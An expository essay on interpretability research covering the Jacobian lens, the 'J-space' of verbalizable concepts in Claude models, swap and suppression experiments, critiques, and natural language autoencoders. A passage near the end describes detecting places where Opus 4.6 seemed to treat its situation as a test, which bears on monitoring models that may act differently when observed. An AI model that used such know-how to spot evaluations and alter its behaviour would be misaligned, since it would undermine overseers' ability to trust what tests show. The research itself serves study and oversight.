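Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it will have and then work out what each one means. A language model's vocabulary of tokens is already a finite list that people can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used this list to look for the concepts that Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. They found a small part of the hidden state that strongly affects what a model reports and how it solves certain problems.

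### One vector for each token

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state affects what the model is likely to write, immediately or later on. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and pick a hidden state h at some layer and token.
2. Compute a Jacobian, the kind of sensitivity table used on the weekday ring, from h to the final layer's hidden state at the same token and at every later one.
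3. Average these tables over all token positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J per layer.
4. Multiply J by U, the matrix that turns final hidden states into token scores. Each row of UJ is the lens vector for one token.

The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular text. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. A push in a different direction raises it by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so only the first direction contributes to the lens vector for "spider".

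The J-lens multiplies a hidden state by J, rescales the result and applies U to rank every token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and treats the hidden state as if it came from the final layer. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

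In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly showed the next token in the last few. The interesting readings came from the layers between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

### Sums of at most 25 vectors

A model has more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors together can rebuild almost any hidden state, and in many different ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time:

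h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

Each v is a lens vector, no strength c is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all such sums. A hidden state's J-space component is the sum closest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the hidden state. The formula is the same as the dictionary reading's, but the dictionary is ready-made and the formula applies to only part of the hidden state.

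*J-Space* estimated how many lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 vectors. At that point, the lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that this is not the share of dimensions the J-space takes up, since different sums of lens vectors point in different directions.

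### A small part with a large effect

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors, leaving the part of the hidden state at right angles to both unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

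They also built a fuller vector for each concept by recording the hidden state just before the model responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. A sum of 16 lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of this vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps using either the part captured by that sum or the remainder.

A second experiment tested intermediate steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to go from webs to spiders and from spiders to 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

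For 90 such questions, the researchers also found a vector for the unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways. About 10% to 15% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space. The table gives the success rates for both experiments.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-step question: target answer ranked first |
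|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming results partly follow from the method, because lens vectors are defined as the directions that make a model say a word. The researchers also scaled all the changes in that experiment to the same length. The J-space part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the test compares how effective the two parts are at equal length, not how much each normally contributes. The result in the last row is less easily explained by these caveats. When the researchers kept the concept's lens strengths at their original values, the remainder lost nearly all its effect, which suggests that it had worked mainly by changing those strengths in later layers.

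The reasoning results are more surprising, since nobody designed the lens to find intermediate steps. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked because the vector for "spider" already contains a little of "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, found this persuasive but got mixed results when repeating the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Nanda reports that the lens worked for several tasks, including some in which the model switched languages. But on two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that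 the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by a simple "capital city" direction. Tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic also failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

If a lens vector is a real unit, different computations should be able to use it. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector in Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

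Overall, 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps of countries worked most often (42 of 48), swaps of months less often, and swaps of animals rarely. None of the 48 swaps of number words worked. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that no single number word matches. The second explanation would fit the way Llama adds numbers, which involves storing a sum as positions on several circles.

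### What the rest of the hidden state can do

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also suppressed the J-space. At each token, across a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They excluded the vectors for tokens that the model was already likely to write next, to avoid simply blocking its answer.

Even when they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment and grammar, and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

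The researchers describe the tasks that survived as automatic and the others as flexible. But they have no rule for predicting which group a new task will fall into, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. Under that definition, calling the tasks automatic can't explain why they survived.

In a more precise test, the researchers held the information constant and varied the task. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model said French when asked to name the language, and its answer switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Results were similar across eight passages, although the lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task.

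They also returned to the character count, which lies on a continuous curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of limited width, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, number words appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S.

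The count therefore seems to take two forms, one that the model uses to break lines and another in number words that appears when a question requires it. Even the second form isn't strictly a single number, since for a line of 40 characters the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

Nanda suggests why only some information would take the form of words. A concept that many parts of a model produce and use needs a consistent direction, much as separate programs need a shared format to exchange data. Information that only one mechanism reads can be in a format specific to that mechanism. The line-break count fits this explanation well, since a model continuing a text uses the count for only one narrow purpose.

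The name of a property can also appear in the lens readings when the text doesn't have that property. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose in the lens readings. They also measured whether the hidden state represented the code as Python after removing its J-space component. This measure barely changed with the instruction, but changed much more with real Python code. The words active in the J-space can therefore differ from what the rest of the hidden state represents about the text.

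### Discreteness that comes from the vocabulary

The lens can only return tokens, so its results look discrete even if the model's concepts are not. In the same commentary collection, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and colleagues note that tokens may match concepts poorly. A vocabulary may have separate entries for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but none for "sheepdog". A model might also distinguish a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to, and no single token expresses this difference.

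The tokenizer also determines which concepts the lens can find. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". In preliminary work, Nanda and two collaborators found that these tokens were active on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing hidden states away from the tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens would miss because no single English token names them.

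Longer lists can fill some of these gaps. On a question that required the unspoken concept of photosynthesis, the J-lens produced only the fragment "phot". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built vectors for about 12,700 common words, each from passages that stopped just before the word. On a new set of two-step questions, these vectors worked about equally well for concepts one to four tokens long, while the J-lens got much worse as concepts got longer. The size of the vocabulary therefore isn't the number of concepts in the model, since a longer list can be used to find concepts missed with a shorter one.

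The figure of 25 isn't a count of concepts either. The researchers call their choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and used different values in different experiments, although the comparison with random directions gives it some support. They also gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only a few. A single idea, such as "animals", can therefore activate dozens of entries.

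The strengths in the sum can also take any value from zero up. In the test with countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of successes from 76 to 101. At normal strength, swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present. The entries on the list are discrete, but recording only whether each one is present would leave out information that the model uses.

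### Is entry all-or-none?

A lens vector could still behave discretely if the model's processing pushed its strength either close to zero or well above it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache study a similar effect in brains, where a faint stimulus can produce either a brief, local response or a strong, widespread one. They accept that an active concept can vary in intensity, but their theory requires its presence to be all-or-none. They said the first draft of the paper did not establish this all-or-none presence, and suggested testing with stimuli of gradually increasing strength.

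A later experiment by the same researchers comes close to this. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]" and replaced the country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions of the blend for 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states for the two unblended names.

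In early layers, the position changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed near one end and then switched sharply to the other as the blend changed. At the most ambiguous blend, most individual sentences ended up near one country or the other. In a note added to their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, though they still write in their heading that this kind of entry "remains to be fully demonstrated".

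The experiment is good evidence of a sharp choice, but the choice isn't limited to concepts in the J-space, because the rest of the hidden state also split into two groups, slightly later and less sharply. The pattern resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found by moving hidden states between prompts. It has the same weakness, since ordinary text never contains a blend of two embeddings.

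Models can keep more of the uncertainty when it comes from the words themselves, as they did with the prompts that split a flight between two weekdays. Both results are compatible with the choice of item being discrete and its strength being graded.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that lens readings are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest, which they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. But a sum of a few features with smoothly varying strengths would produce spikes too.

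### Sentences instead of a list

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May 2026, don't use a fixed list. One network describes a hidden state in ordinary sentences, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserves. Sentences can also express how concepts relate to one another, whereas a reader who gets "spider", "legs" and "eight" from the J-lens has to guess.

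Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared NLAs with a more restricted method of their own, the oracle lens. The lens describes a hidden state in several short phrases, converts each phrase into a vector, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of these vectors. In one test on faulty code, one of its phrases, "delete keys while iterating", identified the error. In Haiku 4.5, the sums explained an average of 31% of the variation in hidden states, after rescaling to even out the variation across directions. NLAs rebuild hidden states considerably more accurately.

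Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, though. Because an NLA's two networks train together, they can come to use words in ways that don't match their ordinary meanings. For example, if the first network adds "on a rainy day" whenever a noun is plural, the second could learn to treat rain as a sign of the plural. The reconstruction would improve even though the description was false. The oracle lens reduces this risk by first training the part that turns phrases into vectors, then freezing it. The researchers think this makes invented details less likely but the reconstruction less accurate.

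One check compared the two approaches on transcripts from Opus 4.6. An automated process used NLA descriptions to mark places where the model seemed to treat its situation as a test. A simple score based on the J-lens was higher at a marked place than at an unmarked one about 85% of the time. Nanda considers this some support for both methods, but is not fully convinced by NLAs for this purpose. The methods may also make the same errors, because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space.

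Even a perfect NLA would not show that hidden states consist of discrete concepts. Text is a discrete code, so the method resembles a very large codebook, and a large enough codebook can also approximate a smooth curve.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that language cannot describe every possible property of a model's hidden states. If hidden states had unlimited precision, there would be more possible properties than finite descriptions. Real hidden states are finite in number, so in principle one could describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list would be far too long to use. The argument also covers all possible properties, and a trained model may use only a tiny fraction of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that experiments must settle whether models use distinctions for which people have no concept. They suggest that researchers could locate such a distinction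 and measure its effects before anyone knows what it means.
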